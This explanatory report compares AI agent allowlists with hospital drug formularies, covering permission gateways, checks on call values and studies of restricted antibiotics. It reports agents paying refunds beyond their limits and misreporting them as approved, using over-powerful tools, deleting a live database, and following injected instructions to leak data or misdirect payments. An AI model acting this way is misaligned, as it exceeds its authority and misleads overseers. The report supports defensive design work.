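# Allowlisted action spaces for AI agents and the cost of cases that fall outside: evidence from restricted drug formularies

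## What an allowlist is, and why drug formularies are a useful comparison

An allowlist is a list of permitted actions, with everything else refused or held by default. People who deploy AI agents use allowlists to keep the agents from doing damage, by limiting them to actions someone has checked in advance. But an allowlist also stops the right action if nobody thought to include it.

Medicine has used the same arrangement for decades. A hospital, insurer or health system keeps a formulary, a list of the drugs it supplies or pays for, and a doctor who wants something else has to request it. Researchers have measured the effects on patients and doctors, and what happens to the requests. AI agents are too new to have such a long record, but in Utah, AI systems now prescribe from fixed drug lists in state-approved pilots.

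### Agents, actions and lists

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that carries out a task by calling tools, which are software functions that do things like search a mailbox, open a web page or send a payment. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop in which the model keeps calling tools until the task is complete. In its example, a user wants to find every mention of some event in recent emails and save a summary to a text file, so the agent searches the mailbox, retrieves the messages and writes the file. Each call, with its details filled in (which mailbox, which file name), is an action, and the action space is the set of actions an agent can take. This space is often far bigger than the task needs because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an agent typically has access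 to all its tools.

A separate program that checks each proposed call against a list gives the same answer every time, provided the agent cannot bypass it. Training a model never to take an action, by contrast, only makes the action unlikely, and how unlikely depends on the model's input at the time.

An allowlist permits only what it names, whereas a denylist permits everything except what it names. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in *Guide to Application Whitelisting* ("whitelist" is the older word for an allowlist), give the example of a kiosk computer for visitors that can run only a web browser and the machine's own security software. Conventional antivirus software on an ordinary computer uses a denylist, blocking programs known to be malicious and letting all others run. The kiosk would therefore refuse a program that nobody has examined even if it were harmless, while the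 ordinary computer would run it even if it were harmful.

Real systems mix allowlists and denylists. *AnovaX* (2026), a paper on a voice assistant for personal computers, describes a filter with an allowlist of eleven tools and a denylist of roughly thirty text patterns, including the word "password" and commands that erase files. If any of these patterns appears in the user's words or the assistant's plan, the filter rejects the whole plan. A crude denylist like this blocks innocent requests too, such as one that merely mentions a password.

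An allowlist can also include outcomes other than yes and no. *Agentao* (2026), which presents a program for running agents and checking their tool calls, bases the permission decision on the tool, the details of the call, the state of the system at that moment and the policy in force. The decision can be "allow", "prompt" or "deny". "Prompt" means that the program asks for confirmation before the call goes ahead. This is a simple form of escalation, in which an agent hands a case to a person or another reviewer for decision.

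### Formularies and the committees behind them

*ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Leber and colleagues, 2021), written for the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists, traces American formularies back to drug lists the military kept as early as the Revolutionary War. Well into the 1960s, most formularies just listed what the pharmacy had in stock. Modern formularies also have rules about who may use each drug, for what and where.

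A hospital's pharmacy and therapeutics (P&T) committee generally decides which drugs go on the list. Its members are mostly doctors, other prescribers and pharmacists, usually with some nurses and administrators. They review the published evidence on a drug, consider its harms and its price, and vote. The *UCSF Pharmacy & Therapeutics Committee Charter* of UCSF Health, a hospital system in San Francisco, provides for 15 voting members who serve two-year terms. Because money from drug companies could influence votes, Ciccarello and colleagues want members to declare their financial ties. Some hospitals keep anyone with a conflict of interest off the committee, and others let that person speak but not vote on certain items.

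Insurers keep formularies as well. Medicare, the US federal health insurance program mainly for older people, has a drug benefit called Part D that private insurers run, and an insurer that uses a formulary for it must have a P&T committee. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) sets the terms in its *Part D Benefits Manual Chapter 6*. Practicing physicians and pharmacists must make up a majority of the committee, and at least one of each must be independent of both the insurer and the drug manufacturers. The committee normally has 180 days from a new drug's launch to decide on it. Its recommendations on which drugs to list bind the insurer, but its recommendations on the conditions attached to those drugs are only advisory, so the insurer, subject to CMS approval, decides much of how hard a listed drug is to get.

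Under a closed formulary, the hospital or insurer does not supply or pay for unlisted drugs without an exception. Most hospitals have a closed formulary, usually with only one or two drugs of each class, according to Pharmacy Times' *Hospital Formulary Management*. An open formulary includes any drug the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved. Parrish (2018), in *What Is a Formulary, Anyway?*, considers the terms "open" and "closed" useless because any formulary is by definition a limited list, but concedes that this is a minority opinion and that the terms are in general use.

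Other restrictions apply to drugs on the list. Under prior authorization, the hospital or insurer supplies or pays for a drug only after a reviewer approves each request. Step therapy requires the patient to try a cheaper drug first. A quantity limit caps the amount over some period. Medicare's page for patients, *Drug plan rules*, gives the example of 30 tablets a month. Hospitals also restrict drugs by specialty and by place. Ciccarello and colleagues mention chemotherapy that only oncologists may order, and neuromuscular blockers (drugs that paralyze the muscles), which a hospital may confine to operating rooms and critical care.

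In therapeutic interchange, the pharmacist replaces the ordered drug with a listed one that should have a similar effect, rather than refusing the order. The pharmacist follows a protocol approved in advance and does not need to call the prescriber, though a prescriber who objects should be able to opt out. In an example from Parrish, a hospital picks cefotaxime as its injectable antibiotic of a certain type and works out the equivalent dose and frequency for each rival product. Ciccarello and colleagues describe dispensing an alternative without the prescriber's prior authorization as illegal, even though the patient might receive the same pills as in an authorized interchange.

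### The comparison, part by part

| In medicine | With an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Prescriber | Agent |
| Drug, with its dose and purpose | Action: a tool call with its details |
| Formulary | Allowlist |
| P&T committee | Policy author, whoever writes the list |
| Exception request | Escalation |
| Patient | Person affected by the action |

The committee is probably the loosest fit among these pairs. It is a standing body with months to consider each drug, and agents may have no equivalent. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with phone apps. An app does one kind of job, so its developer can settle in advance which permissions it needs, whereas an agent learns its job from a sentence that a user has just typed. Their example is "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a site where programmers track their work). The tightest sensible policy lets the agent open that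 page, write in that comment box and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different policy. Some developers therefore have software write a new list for every task, which has no real counterpart in medicine. Formularies resemble the other approach, in which people write one list and keep it for a long time.

Unlike a prescriber, an agent may take instructions from whatever it reads, which creates a security risk. *ToolFence* (2026), a paper on authorizing agents' tool calls, describes a user who asks for a summary of a chat conversation in which one message tells the agent to find a private document and send it to an outside address. Formularies exist to restrain doctors' own choices, and nobody designed them to stop a doctor from following a stranger's instructions.

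Exception requests also carry more information than many agent escalations. According to CMS's *Exceptions*, to get an unlisted drug covered under Part D, the prescriber must submit a statement that the drug is necessary, for instance because every covered alternative would work less well or cause adverse effects. An agent's escalation may only ask the user to click yes or no. A Medicare patient can also file the request personally, while someone affected by an agent's action may not know that a list exists. Whether a lesson from formularies carries over to agents despite these differences depends on the lesson.

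### Two kinds of outside case

An outside case occurs when the list or its conditions do not permit the action the agent or prescriber would choose. It can arise in two ways.

Sometimes the needed action is not on the list. For example, a doctor may want a drug that the hospital does not carry. In an example from *ToolFence*, a user asks an agent to reply to an email with a named file from a cloud drive, but the agent needs to search the drive, which the initial plan did not include.

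At other times the action is on the list but the case falls outside the conditions attached to it. *Formulary Reconciliation* (Martino, Stevens and Park, 2024) gives an example from UC San Diego Health involving tacrolimus, a drug that prevents the rejection of transplanted organs. Any service may order the ordinary form, but only the transplant and the blood and cancer services may order the long-acting form. A cardiologist's request for the long-acting form falls outside these conditions, even though tacrolimus is on the list. Such conditions are common. Of the 1,435 drugs in that system's database, 377 carried a written qualifier, most often a restriction on inpatient use.

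For agents, a bare list of tool names is not enough for the second kind. *ToolFence* gives an example in which a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, and an attacker plants a message supplying a different account. The agent calls the expected payment tool but pays the wrong person. A condition on the recipient would catch this, but it would also hold up an honest payment to a supplier that had just changed banks.

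CMS uses one procedure, the formulary exception, both for listed drugs requested outside their conditions and for drugs missing from the list, but the reviewer's task differs. Someone has already judged a listed drug acceptable in some circumstances, so the reviewer has to decide whether this patient's circumstances differ in a way that matters. A missing drug may never have been reviewed, or it may have been rejected. At UC San Diego Health, "non-formulary" covers both drugs that the committee never considered and drugs that it voted down, so a doctor can't tell from the label alone which applies.

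After a refusal, the prescriber or agent may use a permitted action instead (substitution), take no action (abandonment), or request approval through the exception route, the procedure by which a reviewer can approve a case outside the list. Overcaution is escalating a case that the reviewer judges could safely have gone ahead. Gaming is making a request appear to meet the approval criteria when it does not, as when a doctor writes that a patient has failed on the cheaper drug but the patient never took it. A workaround reaches the goal by a path that avoids both the list and the exception route, as when an agent without permission to delete a file overwrites it with blanks.

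Provisional release lets a restricted action start immediately while its review is pending. Medicare's transition fill is similar. It gives a one-time 30-day supply to patients who are new to a plan and already take a drug that the plan restricts or does not cover.

### Safety lists and cost lists

People restrict an agent's actions mainly to prevent harm. They restrict drugs for that reason and also to save money, and the two reasons often appear together in official language. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires hospitals to have a formulary system "to assure quality pharmaceuticals at reasonable costs." Medicare's page for patients lists both safety and cost as reasons for quantity limits.

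Still, one can usually tell which motive dominates. Keeping paralyzing drugs in the operating room is a safety rule. Step therapy is almost by definition a cost rule, since the first drug is chosen because it is cheaper, though it must also have been proven effective for most people with the condition. Part D leans heavily toward cost. Drug Topics' *Formularies under Medicare Part D* recounts that lawmakers favored formularies on the premise that competition among manufacturers would lower the program's spending. If several drugs do much the same job and the list has room for one or two, each manufacturer has a reason to offer a discount. Lower prices were also the stated aim when CMS later gave insurers more room to use prior authorization and step therapy on certain protected classes of drugs, in a rule titled *Modernizing Part D and Medicare Advantage to Lower Drug Prices* (2019).

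Part D also has safety checks, which CMS treats separately. When a pharmacist enters a prescription, software looks for dangerous interactions, allergies and doses above the FDA's maximum. Insurers can generally apply these checks without submitting them to CMS for approval, which they must do for prior authorization and step therapy. The safety checks also stay on during the transition period. They are roughly denylists, since they name dangerous combinations and let the rest through. So Part D uses the allowlist mostly to control spending and relies heavily on a denylist to catch dangerous prescriptions.

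Most studies of how formularies affect patients concern cost lists, which typically exclude approved drugs mainly because of their price. A patient who cannot get such a drug may lose something and usually avoids no danger, so these studies are a poor guide to how much harm a safety list prevents. They are much better evidence of how a refusal affects the person refused, though they could understate or overstate the effect for AI agents. They could understate it because Part D formularies must normally offer at least two chemically distinct drugs in each class, so a refused patient often has a near equivalent, while an agent whose tool is missing may have nothing. They could overstate it because an insurer saves money when a request for an expensive drug fails, which gives it a reason to tolerate a tiresome exception process that a company running its own agents would mostly not share.

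## How AI agents are limited to permitted actions

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers. The agent may look up orders and pay refunds of up to $50. A customer writes that her $80 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund, which the shop's returns policy entitles her to. The refund tool is on the agent's allowlist, but $80 is over the limit, so this is an outside case. Whether anything stops the agent from paying depends on where in the system the shop has put the limit.

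Most limits on what an agent can do are based on the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access its task requires and should lose any extra access once the step that needed it is over. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces the principle to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder on protecting information in computers. The 1975 paper also called for complete mediation, which means checking every access, so a shop whose agent issues refunds would have to check the four-hundredth as strictly as the first.

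### A limit written in the prompt

The easiest way to limit an agent's refunds is to put "never refund more than $50" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's message. The model then produces a tool call based on those instructions, the customer's complaint and whatever its tools return. The instruction makes an $80 refund less likely, but if the model produces a call for $80, nothing blocks the payment.

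Asking an agent to follow a policy works much of the time. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a paper that generates test environments and policies for agents, measured how often an agent broke the policy in episodes where it had an opportunity to. The agent made a forbidden call in over 98% of these episodes when its prompt did not include the policy. With the policy in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 still made one in about 15%.

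Some failures occur after the model correctly handles an approved exception. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on a series of refunds with a $200 limit. One refund above the limit had a manager's approval, and a similar one later in the series did not. In some runs, the model correctly paid the first and then wrongly paid the second. Several closing summaries listed the second as approved, though only the first had been, so a shop reading them would have found nothing wrong.

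An agent may also break a rule under pressure from a customer. In a test from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account that had not been used to pay for the order, and threatened to complain. The shop's system prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke this rule. When a separate program checked the payment method, the agent refused the request and escalated it to a person.

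Agents can also break rules about the order of steps when those rules are given only as text. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a company that wants its agent to offer an unhappy customer a 30-day extension, then a 50% credit, and only then a refund. When the paper compared three ways of giving an agent this policy as text, the required credit step was on record in 20, 14 and 20 of 30 trials. A guard can instead reject the refund call until the earlier steps have happened.

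A guard like that checks the call itself. It enforces the limit because a few lines of code compare 80 with 50 and refuse the call, regardless of what the customer wrote or how the model reasoned. The guard needs to be ordinary code. *AgentPolicyForge* also tested guards that were models judging each proposed call, and even one trained for the purpose let through about 8% of the violations. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an attacker can still exploit the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate monitor gets wrong.

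### From the tool menu to the network

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes several levels at which a developer can apply least privilege. These include the tools the model sees, the calls it can make at a given step, the values in those calls, the data that comes back, the authority passed to any helper agent, and the files and network addresses the agent can reach.

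A model normally receives a list of tools with a description of each. A shop can leave off the tools for changing prices or deleting accounts. But if it wants its agent to give $20 refunds and not $80 ones, it has to include the refund tool, so leaving tools off the list can't enforce that limit. Hiding a tool also limits the agent only if the surrounding software rejects calls to tools that aren't on the list. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) explicitly makes this an assumption of its method.

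A gateway is a program that sits between the agent and its tools and inspects each call. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one whose policy feature has been generally available since March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026). AWS says that once a customer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks any call that no policy permits. But if the shop's policy permits the refund tool without further conditions, the $80 refund goes through.

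A gateway also needs to be able to tell what each call does. Some agents work a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, and it isn't practical to write rules for which points on a screen are safe to click. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website as a result of the clicks. If the shop's agent used the same refund page as the human staff, the shop would need a similar system to detect the $80.

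A check on the **values in the call** finally stops the refund, because the rule permits the refund tool only for amounts of $50 or less. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* (Cedar is the language in which customers write the rules) has a similar example, in which only a user called John may process refunds, and only of $500 or less. But the rule printed beneath that requirement permits only amounts *below* 500, so John could not refund exactly $500. This is a small slip in a help page, but it shows that the way someone writes down a policy can exclude a case that nobody meant to exclude.

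Rules at this level can also compare a call with the shop's records. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a check that looks up how a customer paid before allowing a refund. In its example, the customer wants $989.70 back on a Mastercard but had paid with a gift card. The check drops the call and returns the reason to the model. The agent explains the rule, the customer agrees to the gift card, and the corrected call goes through. In the kettle example, the agent would learn from such a reason that the amount was the problem and that it should probably find a person to approve it. If it received only an error message, it might conclude that the payment system was down.

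**Files and network addresses.** The shop can run the agent on a machine that can reach only the order database and the payment service. This prevents the agent from sending customer records to a stranger, even if one of its tools has a bug. But an $80 refund goes to the same address as a $20 one, so the network rule allows both. The payment service could cap refunds from the agent's account at $50, which would again be a check on values.

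Limits can also cover the data an agent receives and the work it delegates. An order lookup can return the items and the price without the customer's home address. If the agent hands the complaint to a helper agent, the $50 limit should apply to the helper too. Otherwise, a helper with the shop manager's account would pay the $80 without breaking any rule that applied to it.

A shop could therefore have a short list of tools, a gateway and a locked-down machine and still pay the $80, because only a check on the amount would stop the payment.

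### What the list guarantees

The check on the amount stops any single refund above $50 from passing through the gateway, even if the model is badly mistaken or influenced by an attacker.

A permitted refund can still be wrong. If the agent refunds $50 instead of the $80 owed, the refund passes every check but leaves the customer $30 short. A $40 refund for a parcel that arrived undamaged also passes. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their own method, which hides dangerous tools until someone authorizes them, does not prevent misuse of a tool after authorization, wrong values in a permitted call, or harm from a tool whose risk someone mislabeled.

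Actions that are each permitted can also cause harm in combination. Suppose a customer reports a broken $45 lamp by email, gets no reply, and reports it again by chat. The agent refunds $45 each time. Both refunds are within the limit, but the shop has paid twice for one lamp. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a policy should take into account the sequence of earlier steps as well as the proposed next one, so that a rule could check whether the order had already been refunded.

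The problem is harder to spot when the actions belong to different agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, describes an agent that cannot access sensitive data but can approve someone else's access. Each permission can look innocuous, and a reviewer who checks them one at a time will miss their combined effect. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence which others and reviewing their combined powers. However, the map shows everything that could happen, much of which may never happen in practice.

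Finally, an entry on the list may be so broad that nobody has vetted everything it permits. Many coding agents have a single "run a command" tool, which can list the files in a folder or erase them. A formulary entry that just read "antibiotics" would have the same defect. Something like this seems to have happened in July 2025, when an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the deletion to a configuration that gave the agent permission to write to live data during a development task.

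### Whether agents choose the narrower tool

Allowlists would matter less if agents kept to the least powerful tool on their own. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios, in fields from databases to healthcare. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six tools that could complete it, three of which had more power than the task required. For a question about a calendar, one tool might read only the calendar, while another could also access email and files. The narrower tools returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection, and the agent had five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a scenario against the agent if it used a more powerful tool before trying all the narrower ones.

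Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. All of these models now have newer versions, which may well do better.

GPT-5.2 used powerful tools much more often after errors. It chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after one narrow tool had failed and in 35 after two had. Some of this is arguably reasonable, since many people would try something different after two failed connections. The test counts it as a fault because a third narrow tool was still available. Even so, a temporary network error is a poor reason to use an administrator's account, and this pattern is awkward for anyone who wants to limit an agent.

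General safety training didn't reliably reduce agents' unnecessary use of powerful tools. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with an existing method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. Both became much better at refusing, but unnecessary use of powerful tools fell slightly in one, from 68.8% to 62.5%, and rose in the other, from 50.4% to 60.7%. An instruction to prefer narrow tools helped, but less once tools began to fail. Training aimed specifically at unnecessary use worked better, bringing the rate for Qwen3-8B down to 27.0% with little loss on general tests.

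In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) found a larger effect on tasks that agents carry out with real commands. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks with a penalty for using more authority than the task needed. On 500 new tasks, the share it completed safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%, and errors of excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, so limiting an agent's use of authority need not reduce how many tasks it completes. Some errors remained, however, and Tu and Tu say that such training does not replace permission gates.

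### What happens when agents see fewer tools

A shorter list of permitted tools can make an agent safer and more reliable, because the agent has fewer wrong tools to pick, but the list can also leave out a tool the agent needs. Babu and Iyer (2026) measured both effects in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, using 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files, a library of 100 tools, and four models from Amazon and Anthropic.

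| Tools the model saw at each step | Average number | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole library | 100 | 83% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% |
| Every tool whose inputs were available | 5.7 | 65% |
| Every tool on the shortest route to the goal | 1.9 | 99% |
| Only the next tool on that route | 1 | 99% |

Cutting the list of available tools by keyword lowered task completion by up to 22 percentage points, while cutting it according to what the task needed raised completion by 16. Most of the gain was in the weaker models. Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 48% with the whole library to 94% with one tool, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task in both conditions.

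The 99% figure is less impressive than it looks because the filter had done most of the planning by the time the model saw its single tool. To find the shortest route, the filter needs an exact description of the goal and of what each tool requires and produces. Babu and Iyer supplied all of these, and each task had one intended solution. They acknowledge that the filter may be too restrictive when the descriptions are incomplete or a tool fails, and suggest adding a few fallback tools in such cases.

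Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, show what can happen when the filter sometimes leaves out the right tool. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 120 requests, each of which needed one of 370 tools, and a search program chose which tools to show. When the program showed five tools, the right one was among them 84.2% of the time, and the model picked it in 87.1% of those cases. When the number shown varied, averaging 2.2, the right tool was included only 76.9% of the time, but the model picked it in 93.1% of those cases. Overall, the model picked the right tool slightly more often with five tools (73.3% of requests) than with the varying number (71.7%).

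The loss was larger than average on harder requests. For the 23 requests in which the search program ranked the right tool second to fifth, the five-tool menu always included it, and the model chose correctly 60.9% of the time. The shorter menu included it in only 62.3% of cases, so the model was correct about 48% of the time overall. The experiment forced the model to choose a tool every time, whereas a real agent could say that the right tool was missing, or escalate.

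Iyer and Babu added a further safety condition, under which their filter hides a high-risk tool, such as one that sends email, until a trusted step has established that the action is authorized. They compared it with the earlier filter on 80 tasks in which a dangerous tool looked tempting, and planted malicious instructions in the emails and files that the agent read. All seven models made the dangerous call in 25% of the attacks with the earlier filter and in none with the new one. Every model still completed all the tasks that needed authorization under the new filter.

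Every model scored exactly 25%, which suggests that the test was measuring the filter rather than the models. On a quarter of the tasks, the earlier filter showed the dangerous tool too soon and gave the model no other tool to pick. The new filter's protection also depends on the authorization being genuine. When the attacker's text could forge the authorization, the new filter's rate went back up to 25%.

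The new filter blocked legitimate work at one of its settings. It gives each route to the goal a cost and takes the cheapest:

cost = number of steps + λ × total risk of the steps

A high-risk step counts as 4, and the operator chooses λ, the weight on risk. A dangerous one-step shortcut scores 1 + 4λ. If λ is 0.5, the shortcut scores 3, which is lower than the score of a safe four-step route. The filter therefore picks the shortcut, then blocks it because it is not authorized, and the task fails. If λ is 2, the shortcut scores 9 and the filter picks the safe route. In tests with a scripted agent, half of the tasks that needed authorization failed at the lower setting, and completion over the whole set fell from 100% to 89%. The weaker penalty on risk caused more blocking. An operator who judged the filter only by the attacks it stopped would not have noticed, since it stopped all of them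 at both settings. For much the same reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users.

Checks on individual calls seem to do little harm if the policy is right. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) added an outside check to agents that already had the policy in their prompts, and tested them on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, with 1,968 trials for each model. Where the agents broke the rules, the check improved compliance without lowering task success. But the check enforced the benchmark's own policy, so a correct solution presumably never needed a call that it would refuse. A benchmark of this design therefore cannot measure the harm done when a correct action is refused, as with the kettle refund.

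### What production systems use

Wang and colleagues also surveyed 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026, mainly from public documentation. The systems included coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, as well as general and business agents. Sixteen let people set which tools, files or networks the agent can access, fifteen pause some actions for a person's approval, and fourteen have written policies. None had adopted intent anchoring, a method popular with researchers in which software checks whether each action serves the user's original request.

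Wang and colleagues take this agreement among companies as evidence that human control is the more reliable basis. They may be right, but the popular mechanisms are also easier to build, and the survey did not measure how well any of them worked.

Software enforces some written policies, while others work only if the model obeys them. Five of the 14 policy layers are of the second kind, such as the instruction file that Claude Code users can write. Claude Code also has a list of blocked commands that ordinary code enforces. According to Wang and colleagues, the kind of policy depends largely on who writes it. Developers and administrators write configuration files that software enforces, while ordinary users write plain English and get the weakest protection.

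Most of the policies are also fairly coarse. Nine of the 14 have rules for each tool or resource, and only three have rules that depend on the details of a call, as the shop's $50 limit would. Eleven are fixed before the agent starts work, and none of the systems rewrites its policy during a task, although researchers have proposed several ways to do this. In this respect, the agents people use are more like a hospital with a formulary than the research literature suggests.

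The systems differ in what they permit by default. Aider, a coding assistant, has no sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can access), so it starts with everything permitted. Codex starts with network access off. Claude Code is in between and asks before taking certain actions. These limits tend to loosen with use. A user who tires of being asked clicks "always allow", and the permission stays. Few systems make it easy to see or revoke the permissions that have accumulated. After some months, an agent's list of permitted actions may be much longer than the one somebody originally checked, with additions that nobody has reviewed.

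## What vetting achieves: evidence that restricted lists prevent harm

Unlike a user who clicks "always allow", a hospital committee is supposed to examine a drug before doctors can order it freely. Restricted lists clearly reduce the use of the drugs they restrict. The evidence that they reduce harm to patients is weaker, partly because some of the best studies did not measure harm, and partly because hospitals that restrict drugs usually also teach doctors and audit their prescriptions.

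### How a drug gets on the list

Suppose it is 1999 and a hospital's P&T committee is considering rofecoxib, a painkiller the FDA has just approved and Merck sells as Vioxx. It belongs to a new class called COX-2 inhibitors, and doctors hope it will relieve pain as well as ibuprofen does while causing fewer stomach ulcers. A doctor asks for the drug, and a pharmacist gathers the trials and writes a review. The committee then compares rofecoxib with the painkillers already on the list. Ibuprofen also works and is far cheaper, so the committee has to decide which patients would be better off with rofecoxib, most likely those prone to stomach bleeding. It might therefore list the drug for those patients only.

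The committee vets a drug for a particular use in a particular kind of patient. Martino and colleagues report that at UC San Diego Health, doctors can normally use a listed drug for any purpose the FDA has approved, plus those accepted in any of five standard reference works. A doctor who regularly wants to use it for something else has to ask the committee to expand the entry. One expansion lets eye doctors inject the antibiotic moxifloxacin into the eye. The committee can also narrow an entry, as it did with long-acting tacrolimus.

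Even a precise entry covers only one drug at a time. The antibiotic linezolid and many common antidepressants are each acceptable alone, but together they can cause a dangerous excess of serotonin. A committee can't study every combination in advance. The 1,435 drugs in UC San Diego Health's database make more than a million pairs, and larger combinations add more. A person or a system therefore has to check for interactions when a doctor orders a drug for a particular patient.

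*Targeting antimicrobial restriction* (Past, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) reports on a group of hospitals in and around Salzburg where pharmacists reviewed orders for restricted antibiotics, antifungals and antivirals before releasing them. In 2022 they reviewed 3,897 orders and found a problem in 456 (11.7%). The most common problems were that the order went against guidelines, test results or a specialist's advice, or that the patient had no clear need for the drug. The pharmacists rated only two problems as immediately life-threatening, both of them drug interactions. The committee's earlier approval of each drug could not have prevented those two cases, but the restriction meant that a pharmacist checked the patient's record. To find these problems, the pharmacists also had to review the other 88% of orders, in which they found nothing wrong.

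Vetting also has to continue after a drug is listed. The Salzburg team revises its restricted list every year using resistance data, consumption data and official guidance, and the hospitals' therapeutics committee approves the changes. Old drugs can turn out to be worse than assumed. *Clinical pharmacology in Stockholm 50 years* recounts that Swedish pharmacologists tested some frequently used anticholinergics (drugs that block one of the body's chemical messengers) and found that patients did not absorb them.

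A restricted list becomes outdated without regular maintenance. Martino and colleagues reviewed theirs and found a restriction on a hepatitis C drug that was no longer on the market, as well as several steroid creams labeled "restricted" that the committee had never evaluated. Inconsistent wording had sometimes led staff to approve drugs wrongly, and in one case staff spent several hours getting approval for an appropriate use. The cleanup took three pharmacists about a year of periodic meetings. An agent's allowlist would presumably become outdated in the same way, and faster if its tools change more often than drugs do.

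### Restricting antibiotics

Antibiotics are the best place to look for a safety benefit. Each use gives bacteria another chance to evolve resistance, so an unnecessary course can harm later patients as well as the person who takes it. Many hospitals therefore require preauthorization, the hospital version of prior authorization, for their most powerful antibiotics.

Cochrane's *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics* has the largest body of evidence. It reviews 221 studies published up to January 2015, 58 of them randomized trials. It divides methods of improving prescribing into restriction, which uses rules to limit what doctors can do, and enablement, which gives them advice or feedback.

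In 28 trials with 15,827 patients, 11% of patients died whether or not the hospital was trying to improve its antibiotic prescribing. In 14 trials, these efforts shortened antibiotic treatment by almost two days, from an average of 11. Patients also probably went home about a day earlier. Hospitals can apparently cut a good deal of antibiotic use without increasing deaths, which is reassuring because restrictions could keep a drug from someone who needs it.

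That is evidence that cutting back on antibiotics is safe on average, not that it prevents harm. The closest evidence of prevented harm is a fall in *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on, with a median reduction of 48.6% across seven studies. Resistant bacteria also became less common in the median study, by 12.9% for one broad group and 19.3% for another, but the results varied so widely that some hospitals saw increases. Cochrane rates the certainty of all these infection results as very low.

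Studies of individual hospitals show a similar pattern. *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting* describes a study by White and colleagues of a teaching hospital that introduced preauthorization in the 1990s. Spending on injected antibiotics fell by 32%. In intensive care, the antibiotic imipenem could treat 83% of samples of *Pseudomonas*, a common cause of hospital infections, up from 65% before. Length of stay and mortality did not noticeably change. The review also describes a case in which restricting one class of antibiotics reduced resistance to that class but led doctors to use more imipenem, and resistance in *Pseudomonas* rose by 69%.

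*Evaluating the effects of antimicrobial stewardship program on antimicrobial consumption and resistance* (Morsi, Mosaad and Ahmed, 2026) studied the intensive care unit of a heart hospital in Aswan, Egypt. It compared the six months before a new program with the six months after, with about 1,000 patients in each period. Samples with *Klebsiella*, a common hospital bacterium, fell from 42 to 19. Antibiotic use fell by 23%, though that could have been chance. There was no comparison hospital, and the first period ran from July to December and the second from January to June, so the season or better hygiene might explain some of the improvement. The program introduced preauthorization and audits together, so it is impossible to tell how much the restriction contributed.

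### Did the list do it, or the teaching?

The same difficulty affects much of the antibiotic research. In the 29 trials Cochrane reviewed on whether doctors followed hospital policy, the share of patients treated according to the policy rose from 43% to 58%. But those trials mostly tested enablement, such as advice and feedback, so the 15-point gain is not strong evidence that restriction works.

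Restriction seems to have an effect of its own. When the reviewers compared studies with and without each method, both restriction and enablement were associated with larger improvements, and restriction worked better when hospitals added enablement. Of 29 studies that tracked a restriction over time, 13 included some enablement. This analysis compares hospitals that chose different methods, so it is weaker evidence than a trial that assigned hospitals to either restriction or feedback. One trial and six other studies raised concerns that restrictions delayed treatment and damaged trust between infection specialists and other doctors.

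Many hospitals rely more on audit, in which a specialist reviews treatment that has already started and advises the doctor, than on preauthorization. *Antimicrobial stewardship programs in a network of Canadian acute care hospitals* found that among hospitals with a program, 90% used audit and feedback and 37% used preauthorization. *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs* found that 53% of American children's programs relied mainly on audit, 5% mainly on preauthorization and the rest on both. Hospitals may find audit easier to staff or less likely to annoy doctors, so these figures don't show that it works better.

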